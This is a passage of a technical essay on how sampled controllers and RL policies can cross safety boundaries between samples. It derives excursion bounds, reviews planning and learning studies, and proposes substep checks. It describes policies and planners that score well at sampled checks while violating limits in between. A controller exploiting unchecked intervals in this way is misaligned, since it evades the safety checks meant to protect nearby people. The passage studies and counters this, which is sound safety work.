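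A limit on acceleration gives a second bound. Suppose the second derivative of h is at most M in size. If h goes below zero between the samples, it has a lowest point at some time s, where its rate of change is zero. Starting from a rate of zero, h can rise by at most Md²/2 in d seconds, whether we follow it forwards or backwards in time. One of the two samples is no more than T/2 away from s, and h is at least zero there. The lowest value therefore satisfies

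h ≥ −M(T/2)²/2 = −MT²/8.

On the cart's path t − t², h = t² − t, and its second derivative is always 2. The bound is −2/8 = −0.25, which h reaches halfway between the samples, so no tighter bound holds for all motions with this M.

The bound shrinks with the square of T because the machine has to reverse its direction relative to the boundary. Halving T halves both the time available to cross the boundary and return and the speed that the machine can reverse in that time, so the maximum distance past the boundary is a quarter as large. The table compares the bounds for some of the intervals mentioned earlier, assuming that h is a distance that changes by at most 2 metres per second, with a second derivative of at most 10 metres per second squared.

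| Time between samples | Limit from speed, LT/2 | Limit from acceleration, MT²/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 s (replanning after sixteen actions) | 32 cm | 12.8 cm |
| 0.067 s (arm guided by camera images) | 6.7 cm | 5.6 mm |
| 0.02 s (walking robot) | 2 cm | 0.5 mm |
| 0.005 s (arm under direct torque control) | 5 mm | 0.03 mm |

The first row is valid even though the command changes during the interval, because neither derivation assumes a constant action. But both bounds assume that the next sample is safe, which can't yet be known when the controller chooses its action, so the bounds alone don't give the margin needed at the current sample.

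M can be large even if the machine does not accelerate, because the boundary may be curved. Suppose a drone flying straight at 10 metres per second is on the edge of a round post at two successive samples, 0.2 metres apart. If the post has a radius of 0.5 metres, the drone goes up to 1 centimetre inside it between the samples. If the radius is 0.1 metres, the drone passes through the centre, where it is 10 centimetres inside. This depth equals LT/2, the most that the speed limit allows. The second bound does not apply at the centre, because the signed distance to the nearest edge switches abruptly from falling to rising and so has no second derivative there.

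Impacts break the second bound in a similar way. Suppose the cart starts at x = 0 with v = 1 but does not brake. It hits a rigid bumper at x = 0.5, bounces back without losing speed, and returns to x = 0 after one second with v = −1. These are the same two samples as on the path t − t², but the cart has gone 50 centimetres over the line instead of 25. The bound from the speed limit still holds and gives exactly 50 centimetres. The acceleration bound becomes almost useless, because even if the bounce takes 10 milliseconds, the average acceleration during it is 200 metres per second squared, and the bound would allow an excursion of at least 25 metres.

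A designer can correct the bound by including the largest change, J, that a single impact can make to the rate of h. If the second derivative of h is otherwise at most M, then h falls no lower than −MT²/8 − JT/4. For the bumper, J = 2 and M = 0, which again gives 50 centimetres. Halving the control step T cuts the first term to a quarter but only halves the impact term.

An engineer cannot determine L, M or J from samples alone. If part of a robot vibrates 50 times a second with an amplitude of 1 centimetre, its acceleration reaches almost 1,000 metres per second squared. With this value of M and T = 0.02 seconds, the second bound allows an excursion of nearly 5 centimetres, which is more than the part actually moves. An engineer who estimated M from position samples taken 50 times a second would get zero, because every reading would be the same.

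## Does training favour behaviour that is unsafe only between samples?

If an excursion between samples carries no penalty, training does nothing to remove it. Training favours the excursion only if the excursion also improves the score at the samples. Whether it does depends on the reward function, and for the cart an ordinary reward function is enough to make this happen.

### A reward that makes the cart swing for ever

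Suppose the designer wants the cart to go to x = 0 and stay there. The reward for each control step is −x² at the next sample, and effort is free. No policy can do better than a total of zero, which requires x = 0 at every sample after the first. By the one-step map, the action must therefore satisfy x + vT + uT²/2 = 0. This has a single solution:

u = −2(x + vT)/T²

The next velocity is then v + uT = −v − 2x/T.

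After one step the cart is at x = 0, so the rule becomes u = −2v/T and the velocity changes from v to −v. The next step changes it back. The cart oscillates forever, moving |v|T/4 to one side and then the same distance to the other, and passes through zero exactly at the sampling instants.

For example, let T = 0.2 seconds and let the cart start at rest at x = −0.1 metres. People are working beyond the 3-centimetre mark, so h(x) = 0.03 − x. The policy first accelerates the cart at 5 metres per second squared, so it reaches x = 0 one step later, moving at 1 metre per second. From then on the acceleration alternates between −10 and +10 metres per second squared at each step, and the cart swings 5 centimetres to either side of zero. It passes the 3-centimetre mark every 0.4 seconds and stays beyond it for about 0.13 seconds each time. The sampled positions are −10, 0, 0, 0 centimetres and so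 on, all of which are safe.

No other policy has zero cost from the first step on. Under constant acceleration, the cart's displacement during a step of length T is (v + v′)T/2, where v and v′ are its velocities at the start and end of the step. A moving cart that starts the step at zero can end it at zero only if v′ = −v. Any policy that damps the swing must therefore produce a nonzero position at some sample, whatever the discount factor.

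A gentler policy would accelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared for one step and brake at 2.5 for the next. The cart is then sampled at −10, −5 and 0 centimetres, and it stays at zero without having overshot it. This policy's total reward is −0.0025, so it ranks below the swing. If we instead integrate x² over continuous time, the swinging cart has the larger integral after 0.6 seconds, and its integral keeps growing.

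### Costs on effort and velocity

Penalising effort removes the perpetual swing, because swinging takes effort in every step and standing still takes none. A larger penalty makes the swing die out faster. Suppose the reward includes a penalty of ρu², with ρ chosen so that an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared is penalised as much as being 1 centimetre off target. The policy with the highest undiscounted total reward then reduces the swing by about 18% in each control step. If ρ is 100 times smaller, the reduction is only about 2%.

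The designer could instead subtract μv², using the velocity at the next sample. After the first step, the best policy multiplies the velocity in each control step by

−(1 − s)/(1 + s), with s = 2√μ/T.

If the penalty for a speed of 1 metre per second equals the penalty for 1 centimetre of position error, s is 0.1 and the swing again shrinks by 18% per step. If it equals the penalty for 10 centimetres, s is 1 and the best policy is the calm one above.

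The velocity cost works here because the cart is moving fast at the samples. It would not help with the previous section's cart on a spring, where the action has no effect on the samples. In that case, only a cost on effort would train the policy not to act on the cart.

### Ripple under deadbeat control

Control engineers met the same problem in *deadbeat control*, which brings the error at the samples to zero in a finite number of steps. The machine may still oscillate between samples after that, which is called *ripple*. Karybakas and Barbargires (1996), in *Explicit Conditions for Ripple-Free Dead-Beat Control*, trace ripple to the negative *zeros* of the sampled system. If a system has a zero at a and starts in the right state, the actions 1, a, a², a³ and so on can move it without any effect at the samples. When a is negative, these actions alternate in sign. The cart has a zero at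 −1, which gives the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 that the swing policy produces. This sequence neither grows nor dies out.

Karybakas and Barbargires also derive a condition for avoiding ripple. Let f₁, f₂, …, f_N be the fractions of the distance to a new target that the system covers in steps 1 to N. These fractions must add up to 1, and for a simple zero at a they must also satisfy

f₁a^(N−1) + f₂a^(N−2) + … + f_N = 0.

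For the cart, a = −1. A single step cannot satisfy both equations, and two steps can do so only if f₁ = f₂ = ½. This is the calm policy, which covers 5 centimetres in each step. Removing the ripple therefore takes one extra control step. The same is true in a worked example in NPTEL's *Deadbeat Response Design*, where the samples settle after three periods but ripple remains, and removing it takes a fourth period.

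The cart is one example of a broader class of systems. Ohnishi, Strijbosch and Oomen (2022) note in *State-tracking iterative learning control in frequency domain design for improved intersample behavior* that sampling creates a zero near −1 whenever the system's relative order is even. The relative order is roughly the number of times the system integrates the action before the action affects the measured output. It is two whenever the action is a force on a mass and the measured output is the mass's position.

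A learning algorithm can find the swing through trial and error. In *iterative learning control*, a machine repeats one task and an algorithm corrects the command signal after each trial. In *Suppressing Intersample Behavior in Iterative Learning Control*, Oomen, van de Wijdeven and Bosgra simulated the same system as the cart, a unit mass under a held force, with a feedback controller that acts 100 times a second. They scored the position error both at the samples and on a time grid four times finer. Both error scores started at 52.0. Over ten trials, the score at the samples fell to 0, while the score on the finer grid fell only to 10.3.

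When the algorithm learned from velocity errors instead, the cost at the samples fell from 4.0 to 0, but the cost on the finer grid rose from 1.0 to 1.8. Oomen and colleagues still consider the motion between samples acceptable in that case. When the algorithm learned from position errors, they attribute the ripple to its cancelling the zero at −1, and they note that the zero stays there at any sampling rate. A small penalty on the command signal reduced the ripple considerably but slightly increased the error at the samples.

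A later paper, *Improving intersample behavior in discrete-time system inversion* (Van Zundert, Ohnishi and colleagues, 2020), also reports that perfect tracking at the samples worsens intersample behaviour. For the cart, Ohnishi and colleagues compared a controller that matches the target position at every sample with one that matches both position and velocity at every second sample. The second controller has some error at the samples in between, but it follows the target more closely over the whole motion. They also tested a learning version of the method on a real motion system, where it gave better intersample behaviour than learning from the output alone.

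### Constraints enforced only at grid points

Ripple concerns tracking accuracy, whereas research on trajectory planning deals more directly with safety limits. A planner computes a whole motion in advance by minimising a cost function subject to constraints. Das, Ganguly and colleagues (2023) explain in *A novel trajectory optimization algorithm for continuous-time model predictive control* that the usual methods replace a constraint at every instant with constraints at finitely many grid points. Removing the constraints between grid points can lower the minimum cost but never raise it. The minimum falls whenever a motion that breaks the limit only between grid points has a lower cost than every motion that respects it throughout.

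One of their test cases, the Bryson–Denham problem, is the cart with a position limit. The cart leaves x = 0 with velocity 1 and must return there after one second with velocity −1, without going beyond x = 1/9. The planner can vary the acceleration u continuously and must minimise the integral of u². Das and colleagues give 8 as the lowest possible value of this integral. The other rows of the table come from solving the same problem with the limit enforced at fewer instants.

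| Where the limit applies | Lowest cost | Farthest position |
|---|---|---|
| At the start and end only | 4 | 0.250 |
| At the start, middle and end | 7.70 | 0.120 |
| At every instant | 8 | 0.111 |

If the planner checks the limit only at the start and end, the best motion is the path t − t² from the previous section, which halves the cost and goes more than twice as far as the limit allows. With a third grid point in the middle, the cart is exactly at the limit there but goes beyond it both before and after. The violation is much smaller, but minimising the cost has placed it between checks.

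Planners for aircraft and rockets behave in the same way. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction* (Elango, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares a planner that checks constraints only at grid points with one that accounts for violations at every instant, using the same sparse grid for both.

| Problem | Cost with limits at grid points | Cost with limits at every instant |
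|---|---|---|
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 5.06 | 47.91 |
| Landing a rocket, with rotation | 170.1 kg | 180.5 kg |
| Landing a rocket, as a point mass | 351 kg | 352.4 kg |

In the obstacle problem, the acceleration fell below its required minimum between grid points. Elango and colleagues conclude that the planner lowers the cost "at the expense of inter-sample constraint violation". However, part of the difference in cost in the obstacle problem and the landing with rotation may come from the two planners settling on different solutions. Both problems are *nonconvex*, which means that a planner can settle on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. The point-mass landing is convex, so this explanation does not apply, but the saving there is only 0.4%.

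These comparisons measure the gain in cost. *Six-Degree-of-Freedom Aircraft Landing Trajectory Planning with Runway Alignment* (Kim, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) reports the size of the violation itself. Its simulated airliner may roll at most 15 degrees to either side and starts the approach at a roll of 14 degrees. When the limit was enforced only at the grid points, the planned roll stayed within it at every grid point but exceeded 30 degrees during the first interval. The planner's cost also penalised rotation speed, but only at the grid points. Adding an integral of the violation over each interval kept the roll within the limit throughout the flight.

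### Would a learned policy do the same?

The swing is provably optimal for the cart's reward, and the planning results show that in practice optimisation can exploit the gaps between samples. But none of these experiments used a neural network policy trained by reinforcement learning. A planner optimises one motion from one starting point, with a known model and a fixed grid, whereas a policy has to work from many starting points. A violation that falls between samples in one run may therefore fall on a sample in another and incur a penalty.

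There are several other reasons to expect learned policies to exploit the gap between samples less precisely, and the cart example shows how strong each one is.

**Exploration noise.** Training usually adds random noise to the actions, but on the cart this does not discourage the swing. The noise adds the same expected cost wherever the policy aims, so aiming for x = 0 at the next sample is still best. The swing policy also does nothing to damp the velocity, so the random errors build up. If the cart starts at rest on the target and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared, then after 100 control steps the samples are typically 2 millimetres off, while the cart swings about 2 centimetres each way. Noise is more useful against a policy that keeps its samples just short of a hazard, because some samples will land inside the hazard.

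Randomising the timing or dynamics gives the policy a reason to damp the swing, and the reason is stronger the faster the cart swings. If the length of the control step varies unpredictably by 10%, a cart swinging at 1 metre per second misses zero by about 2 centimetres at the next sample. A 10% error in motor strength has the same effect. Each step of swinging then adds a penalty of about 0.0004, whereas bringing the cart to rest adds about 0.0025 once, so stopping gives a lower total penalty after about six steps.

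**Smoothness penalties.** Designers often penalise large or rapidly changing actions. The swing reverses the action at every decision, which is the fastest change possible, so it incurs a large penalty. But penalising effort can also encourage violations between samples. In the Bryson–Denham problem, the only objective is to minimise effort, and the planner halves it by crossing the limit between the points where the limit is checked. Likewise, a policy that has to turn round before a boundary may incur a smaller penalty by braking gently and crossing the boundary between samples.

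**Function approximation.** A neural network only approximates the best policy, but the swing does not require much precision. With T = 0.2 seconds, the rule is u = −50x − 10v, which even a very small network can represent. Training does not have to reach the exact optimum either. From the same starting point as before, a policy whose swing shrinks by 10% per step has a total cost of 0.00013, compared with 0.0025 for the calm policy, so it gets about 95% of the benefit of the perfect swing. Its first swing still takes the cart to 4.5 centimetres, past the 3-centimetre line.

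The motor's strength limits the effect more reliably. By the acceleration bound in the previous section, a cart that can accelerate at no more than 10 metres per second squared can swing by up to 5 centimetres when T is 0.2 seconds, but only by 0.5 millimetres when T is 0.02 seconds, or 50 decisions a second. A policy that makes decisions this often may therefore gain little from the swing, although impacts and flexible parts can still cause larger excursions.

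Calculations on a cart cannot show how often trained policies exploit the gap between samples in driving, drones, legged robots or power electronics. A direct test would take a policy trained at one step length, replay it with the same held actions and evaluate h at every physics substep. Because an untrained policy also crosses boundaries between samples, the test would have to measure the share of all violations that the samples miss at several stages of training. If that share rises as the reward improves, but does not rise for an otherwise identical policy penalised for violations at every substep, then training is moving violations into the interval between samples.

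## Why not simply make the control step shorter?

A shorter control step leaves less time for anything to happen unseen. By the acceleration bound derived earlier, a safety function h whose second derivative is at most M can fall no lower than −MT²/8 between two safe samples. A designer who can tolerate an excursion of depth e therefore needs

T ≤ √(8e/M).

For an excursion of 1 millimetre and M = 10 metres per second squared, this gives a step of 28 milliseconds, which is longer than the usual 20-millisecond step of a walking robot. For a vibrating part with M = 1,000, it gives 2.8 milliseconds, or about 350 decisions a second.

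A shorter step also lets the controller react sooner. In an earlier example, the cart stopped 19 centimetres past the line because it reached its braking point just after a sample, and the next sample came 0.2 seconds later. At 1 metre per second, a control step of T seconds can move the stopping point by at most T metres, so with T = 0.02 the cart would stop at most 2 centimetres past the line.

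In principle, shortening the control step cannot make the best possible policy worse, because a controller that decides every 0.02 seconds can imitate one that decides every 0.2 seconds by choosing the same action ten times in a row. But training has to find that policy. Park, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, explain why both main families of learning algorithms tend to fail when the step becomes very short.

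### The shrinking difference between actions

One family learns the long-run value of states and actions. V(s) is the expected total future reward when the controller starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the same total when the controller first holds action a for one control step and then follows its policy. The controller improves by choosing actions with a higher Q. With a reward rate r, a next sample s′ and the same discounting constant β as before,

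Q(s, a) = T r(s, a) + e^(−βT) V(s′).

In a short step the state moves only a little. If f(s, a) is the rate at which the state changes, then s′ is approximately s + T f(s, a), and V(s′) is approximately V(s) + T ∇V(s)·f(s, a), where ∇V lists the slopes of V in each coordinate. Replacing e^(−βT) with 1 − βT and dropping terms in T² gives

Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + T A(s, a), with A(s, a) = r(s, a) + ∇V(s)·f(s, a) − βV(s).

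A, the *advantage rate*, measures how quickly the controller gains or loses by holding action a instead of following its policy. It does not depend on T, so the difference in Q between two actions shrinks in proportion to T, while V stays about the same size.

Suppose the cart is approaching the line, and each extra metre per second lowers V by 1. If the reward rate is the same for both actions, braking at 4 metres per second squared instead of coasting raises Q by about 4T. This is 0.8 for T = 0.2, 0.08 for T = 0.02 and 0.008 for T = 0.002. If a neural network's errors in estimating Q differ by 0.05 between braking and coasting, it still ranks braking higher at the longest step. At the shortest step, 0.05 is about six times the difference the network has to detect, so the cart may coast when it should brake.

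The derivation assumes that V changes smoothly, which fails at the last point from which a cart can still avoid a crash. Coasting for one more step there loses a great deal, however short the step is. But the states where one step matters this much form a strip only about vT wide, so the learner encounters them less often as T shrinks.

According to Park and colleagues, Baird first described this collapse of Q into V informally, and Tallec and colleagues later proved it. Baird's remedy, *advantage updating*, is to learn (Q − V)/T, which keeps the differences between actions the same size as the step T shrinks. Tallec and colleagues extended it to deep neural networks and showed on classic control problems that the results no longer depended strongly on the length of the step.

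Even with the right scaling, a shorter control step means more steps over which errors can build up. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (Blanchet, Hao and Xu, 2026) cites an earlier guarantee by Duan and Wainwright whose leading term contains the fourth power of the number of steps. For a run of fixed duration, making the step ten times shorter multiplies that factor by 10,000. The guarantee is an upper limit on the loss during learning, so the actual loss may grow much more slowly.

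### Noisier gradients and weaker exploration

Policy-gradient algorithms, the other family, adjust the policy directly. They add random noise to its actions, record the total reward of each run and make the actions from high-scoring runs more likely. They don't compare Q-values, but a short control step causes other problems.

The simplest example is a policy with one adjustable number, an offset that it adds to every action. Let the noise have standard deviation σ, and write the noise in step i as σεᵢ, where εᵢ has variance 1. If a run has N steps and total reward R, the usual estimate of how R responds to the offset is

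G = (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N)R/σ.

The sum in brackets has variance N. Suppose that R still varies from run to run when the noise in the actions is the same, because of gusts of wind for example, and that this variance is at least c. Then the variance of G is at least Nc/σ². A run of duration D has N = D/T steps, so the bound is

variance of G ≥ Dc/(Tσ²).

Park and colleagues prove a bound of this form for neural network policies with Gaussian noise, where σ is the smallest noise level among the action's components. If the variance grows as fast as the bound, a step ten times shorter requires ten times as many runs for an equally precise estimate. Each run also contains ten times as many decisions, so the learner must process a hundred times as many in total.

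The bound is trivial if c is zero, as in a simulator where neither the starting state nor the motion is random. Practical algorithms also use standard techniques to reduce the variance, but Park and colleagues still expect it to explode in random environments unless the learning rate or the amount of data per update changes.

Noise that varies independently from step to step also explores less when the steps are short, because successive pushes cancel. If the cart starts at rest and its policy adds random accelerations with standard deviation σ, its position after a time D has a standard deviation of about

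σ√(D³T/3).

The table uses σ = 1 metre per second squared. The middle columns refer to a run of 10 seconds.

| Control step | Decisions per run | Lower bound on gradient variance, relative to T = 0.2 s | Spread of the cart's position after 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 50 | 1 | 26 cm |
| 0.02 s | 500 | 10 | 8.2 cm |
| 0.002 s | 5,000 | 100 | 2.6 cm |

A learner that explores less finds out less about danger. If the line were 20 centimetres from the start, the cart would be past it after one second in about 22% of runs with the longest step, 0.7% with the middle one and practically never with the shortest. The learner would therefore receive the penalty less often with shorter steps.

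*Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Ouyang and Zhang, 2025) proves a general version of this averaging. When a controller draws random actions at fixed times and holds each one until the next draw, the motion approaches that of a system driven by the policy's average effect as the step shrinks. For sufficiently smooth systems, the error in expected outcomes is proportional to the step. This result supports algorithms that assume the averaged system, but the cart's random accelerations average to zero, so its motion in the limit contains no exploration.

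One remedy is to make the noise persist, so that it pushes in the same direction for a fixed time instead of a fixed number of steps. Another is to hold actions for longer. Park and colleagues repeat an action until the state leaves a region the policy has chosen.

### When longer steps learn better

Experiments with Atari games show that these problems can outweigh the benefit of frequent decisions. On many games, learning algorithms find substantially better policies when they skip frames. Skips as long as 180 frames, or 3 seconds of play, have worked well.

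How much the player loses by not responding during a skip depends on the game. The loss is small if delaying a change of action by a moment would rarely alter the outcome, but large if the player has to dodge a shot within a few frames. Skipping also leaves fewer decisions in the game, each with a larger effect on the score, which can make learning easier. When this benefit outweighs the loss of control, training at the longer step produces a better policy than training at the shorter one, even though a still better policy exists at the shorter step.

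Robot simulations also need a control step suited to each task. Park and colleagues note that the standard MuJoCo tasks use steps ranging from 0.008 seconds for a hopping robot to 0.05 seconds for a double pendulum.

Choosing the step by the training score is risky if the score leaves out what happens between samples. Under the acceleration bound, lengthening the step from 0.02 to 0.2 seconds makes the deepest possible excursion 100 times deeper. In the Atari experiments, the training setup can add up the rewards from skipped frames, so good results with long skips do not show that a robot could safely use equally long steps.

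### Methods designed for short steps

Several recent methods start from the continuous-time problem so that training stays stable as T shrinks. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State*, Cheng, Guo and Zhang (2025) begin with a weakness in advantage updating. Dividing by T enlarges the noise along with the difference between actions.

Value-learning algorithms commonly compare the value estimate V at one sample with the reward received plus V at the next sample. In a system with continual random disturbances, the predictable part of the change in V over a step of length T is of order T, but the random part is of order √T. Dividing the change by T to get a rate leaves a predictable part of constant size and a random part of order 1/√T, so the variance grows like 1/T as the step gets shorter. Cheng and colleagues prove this growth for the usual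 one-step update. They also prove that the variance stays bounded if the algorithm compares samples a fixed time apart, such as 0.1 seconds, however many steps that takes.

CT-DDPG learns V and the advantage rate separately and compares samples several steps apart. On a simple problem with one state variable, a competing one-step method learned faster at a step of 0.001 but deteriorated at 0.00001, whereas CT-DDPG remained robust.

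Cheng and colleagues then trained policies for four simulated tasks, including two walking robots, while applying random forces. Two widely used algorithms, DDPG and SAC, performed reasonably well at the standard step lengths but much worse with shorter steps and stronger noise. CT-DDPG had the best returns in most settings. However, it compared samples between 2 and 10 steps apart, so the time between them was not fixed, unlike in the theorem. The researchers also measured only reward and switched off the rule that ends a run when a robot is in an unhealthy state, so their results do not show whether the policies were safer.

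Blanchet and colleagues study *regret*, the total reward that the learner misses over K runs compared with the best policy. They give conditions under which regret grows only like log K, with constants that do not depend on the step length T. When the network's error in estimating how Q changes with the action is of order T/√k after k runs, the loss per step is of order T/k. A run of duration D has D/T steps, so it loses about D/k in total, whatever the step length.

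The guarantee's constants can grow exponentially with the duration of the run, and Blanchet and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable for the general class of problems they consider. The guarantee also compares the learner with the best policy for an approximate model that computes the motion with one Euler step per decision, so learning that policy quickly does not show how well it controls the real system.

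Pham, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Discretization Error from Regularized Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time Stochastic Control*, study this remaining gap. They take the best policy for a discrete-time problem that rewards random variation in the actions, apply it to the continuous-time system and compare it with the true optimum. Let λ be the weight of the reward for randomness and N the number of control variables. For small λ and T, the loss in value is at most

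Cλ|ln λ| + Cλ^(−N) T|ln T|,

where C is a constant. The first term is the cost of acting randomly and the second is the cost of the control step. For a fixed λ, the second term is almost proportional to T. However, reducing λ to shrink the first term makes the second larger. With the best compromise, and ignoring logarithms, the total is of order T^(1/(N+1)). Halving this bound takes a step 4 times shorter for the cart, which has one control variable, but 512 times shorter for a robot with eight motors. The actual loss may fall faster, since this is only an upper bound.

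A fourth method calculates how a small change in the policy's parameters shifts the whole trajectory, and therefore its cost, instead of scoring random actions. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026) use it in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* to train a policy against the worst case in a set of possible laws of motion. They prove that approximating the trajectory with Euler steps of length T causes an error in the gradient that is at most proportional to T, though the constant can grow exponentially with the duration of the run. In their experiments on a standard control problem with neural network dynamics, continuous-time algorithms did better than robust discrete-time ones. The calculation needs a model of the motion, which an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm does not.

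The results on rewards are somewhat relevant to safety. As T shrinks, the sum of sampled penalties approaches the penalty accumulated over continuous time, so a method that works at very short steps can account for time spent in an unsafe region. But this total understates the harm of a very brief collision, such as the one between the drone's rotor and the rope.

### A safety test with different step lengths

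*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of the step length on safety tasks. Its method trains a network to estimate the smallest safety margin in the rest of a run, assuming the best possible control and the worst disturbances. To choose an action, the method calculates the next state for the highest and lowest setting of each control and compares the network's estimates for those states. The difference between these estimates is roughly proportional to the step length T, so the method has the same problem as Q-learning.

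Feng and colleagues prove that, for many systems, policies that use only extreme settings can follow the best continuous motion as closely as desired if the control step is short enough. In their experiments, though, the trained policies did not always improve with a shorter step.

Two of the tests used a car with constant forward speed and a two-link robot arm. The policy chose actions at the same intervals as in training, while the simulator advanced the physics in small fixed steps to approximate continuous motion. For nearly all the starting states that a precise numerical solution identified as safe, the policies kept the system safe, except when the control step was 0.5 seconds.

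In the third, harder test, two cars travelling in opposite directions had 8 seconds to pass a stranded vehicle on a narrow road and reach their goals without colliding. The table shows the results from 20,000 starting states for each step length.

| Control step | Successful runs | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 s | 82.01% | 1.9 hours |
| 0.05 s | 99.71% | 1.1 hours |
| 0.075 s | 93.49% | 0.9 hours |
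| 0.1 s | 96.31% | 0.8 hours |
| 0.125 s | 99.99% | 0.7 hours |
| 0.15 s | 99.98% | 0.6 hours |
| 0.3 s | 78.75% | 0.6 hours |

With the shortest step, about 3,600 runs failed, compared with about 2 at 0.125 seconds. Feng and colleagues attribute the failures at short steps to errors building up over more decisions and to errors in the learned values having a greater effect. They think that at 0.3 seconds the approximation of the motion within each step becomes too crude.

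The success rate does not rise and fall smoothly, and the table gives no spread across training runs, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance. Feng and colleagues also used the same network design for every step length. It had to cover 320 decisions at 0.025 seconds, compared with 64 at 0.125 seconds, so a larger network might have done better at the shorter step.

It is also unclear how well the test detected collisions between decisions, because Feng and colleagues describe the small physics step for the first two systems but do not specify one for the narrow road. Two cars approaching each other at their top speed of 7 metres per second move 1.75 metres relative to each other in 0.125 seconds. A collision means that their centres are less than 2 metres apart, so if the test checked only once per control step, it could miss cars that came up to 20 centimetres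 too close. With a 0.3-second step, the relative movement is 4.2 metres, and the test could miss even a head-on collision.

If the test checked for collisions only once per control step, the success rates at long steps may be too high. Missed collisions cannot explain the poor result at 0.025 seconds, where the same calculation gives an unseen overlap of less than 1 centimetre. The table is therefore better evidence that a short step can harm learning than that a step of 0.125 seconds is safe. A run also counts as a failure if the car does not reach its goal in time, so a failed run may not have involved a collision.

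### Limits set by the hardware

A real machine's hardware limits how short the control step can be, however good the learning algorithm is. The controller gains little from choosing a new action before a new measurement arrives, and the machine needs time to compute and transmit each action before carrying it out.

Feng and colleagues encountered both limits when they used their method to keep a small remote-controlled car from hitting the edges of a track. The car's laser scanner took 7 readings a second, so at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second the car travelled 21 centimetres between readings. A controller with a 20-millisecond step would make about seven decisions per reading. Position estimates from the scanner also drifted badly at higher speeds, so the team used a motion-capture system instead.

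In Feng and colleagues' experiment, a laptop calculated the commands and sent them to the car over Wi-Fi. Computation and communication took about 50 milliseconds, during which the car could travel 7.5 centimetres. With a 20-millisecond step, two more samples would arrive before the command based on the first took effect. The method was trained to withstand disturbances of this kind, and the car completed ten laps without a collision. A controller can therefore tolerate some delay, but a shorter control step would not have removed the delay.

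Motors also limit how short the control step can be. Cheng and colleagues point out that drawing random actions at very high frequencies produces irregular commands that may be impractical on real systems. The step still has to match the hardware when a policy is trained in simulation. Park and colleagues note that a policy trained at the best step for the simulator may not transfer to a machine whose sensors sample at a different rate.

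### Deciding and checking at different rates

In the usual training environment, T sets both how often the controller decides and how often the program checks safety, but these rates can differ. For example, a simulated cart can hold each action for 0.2 seconds while the program evaluates h every 5 milliseconds. The learner still makes 50 decisions in 10 seconds, and the difference in value between braking and coasting remains large enough to detect. With M = 10 metres per second squared, the deepest excursion that the checks can miss falls from 5 centimetres to 0.03 millimetres.

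Checking more often during training can teach the cart to brake one decision earlier, but it still has to wait up to 0.2 seconds for its next decision before it can brake. Training therefore needs checks frequent enough to detect danger, and the control step must still be short enough for the machine to respond to it.

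## How can training be made to count what happens inside a step?

A designer can keep the control step as it is and change only the penalty that the training environment assigns to it. On the cart's path x = t − t², a penalty equal to the squared position is zero at both samples. Halfway through the step, however, the cart is at x = 1/4, so one extra check there adds 1/16 to the penalty.

Such a check can also change which policy is best. Suppose the reward that favoured the perpetual swing over the calm policy also subtracts x² at the midpoint of each step. From the same start, the swing incurs a penalty of 0.0056 in the first step and 0.0025 in each later step, while the calm policy's penalties total 0.0103. After three steps, the swing's total penalty is already larger.

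### Checking h at every physics substep

The simulator computes the intermediate states anyway, so the *step* function needs only a few more lines:

```
step(action):
    worst = h(state)
    time_unsafe = 0
    depth_integral = 0
    repeat for each physics substep of length dt:
        apply the action
        advance the physics by one substep
        value = h(state)
        worst = min(worst, value)
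        if value < 0:
            time_unsafe = time_unsafe + dt
            depth_integral = depth_integral - value * dt
    any_violation = 1 if worst < 0, otherwise 0
    worst_depth = max(0, -worst)
    cost = one of the four results
    from the state at the end, compute the
        observation, reward and termination
    return all of these
```

If a violation should end the episode, the program can also set the termination signal whenever *any_violation* is 1.

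The cost now depends on the action and the state at the start of the step. A Markov decision process allows this by definition, so ordinary learning algorithms can use the cost without being modified. An algorithm that predicts the next sample and recalculates the cost from that prediction would again miss what happens between samples.

The program also has to read up-to-date values. In mjlab, a framework for training robots in the simulator MuJoCo, the positions of a robot's bodies lag behind its joint angles by one substep inside the loop. A check on those positions would miss the last state of the control step, and the first check of the next step would attribute that state to the next action.

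### Four ways to combine the checks

The four results can rank the same two motions differently. The table applies them to the path t − t², where everything to the right of zero is unsafe, and to the earlier foot landings on a softer and a harder surface, with the same 250-newton force limit.

| Cost of one control step | Path t − t² | Softer landing | Harder landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
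| Worst violation | 0.25 m | 66 N | 2,910 N |
| Time in violation | 1 s | 4.2 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Integrated depth | 0.17 m·s | 0.18 N·s | 1.76 N·s |

These are the exact values for continuous motion. With four substeps, the program would calculate 0.75 seconds and 0.16 metre-seconds for the cart.

A fixed penalty for any violation trains the policy to stay out of the unsafe region altogether, which suits a drone near a rope. But reducing an excursion from 10 centimetres to 1 doesn't reduce the penalty. Early in training, when every action the policy tries may lead to a violation, the penalty therefore gives it no direction in which to improve.

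The worst violation does provide that direction, and it suits force peaks, where the maximum causes the damage. But it gives the policy no incentive to leave the unsafe region sooner within the same step.

Time in violation is a good measure of harm that builds up with exposure, such as a patient's blood pressure staying too low. For impacts, it can wrongly favour the harder landing, which receives less than a quarter of the softer one's penalty because the contact is so short.

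Integrated depth counts both the severity and the duration of a violation, so the policy can trade one for the other. Being 10 centimetres over the line for 0.1 seconds adds the same penalty as being 1 centimetre over it for a second.

The choice also changes the meaning of the budget d in a constrained problem. The earlier cart that swings 1 centimetre past its line in every other control step has a total sampled cost of zero. Its four totals after 20 seconds are:

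- 50 control steps with a violation
- 0.5 metres of worst violations
- 7 seconds in violation
- 0.047 metre-seconds of integrated depth

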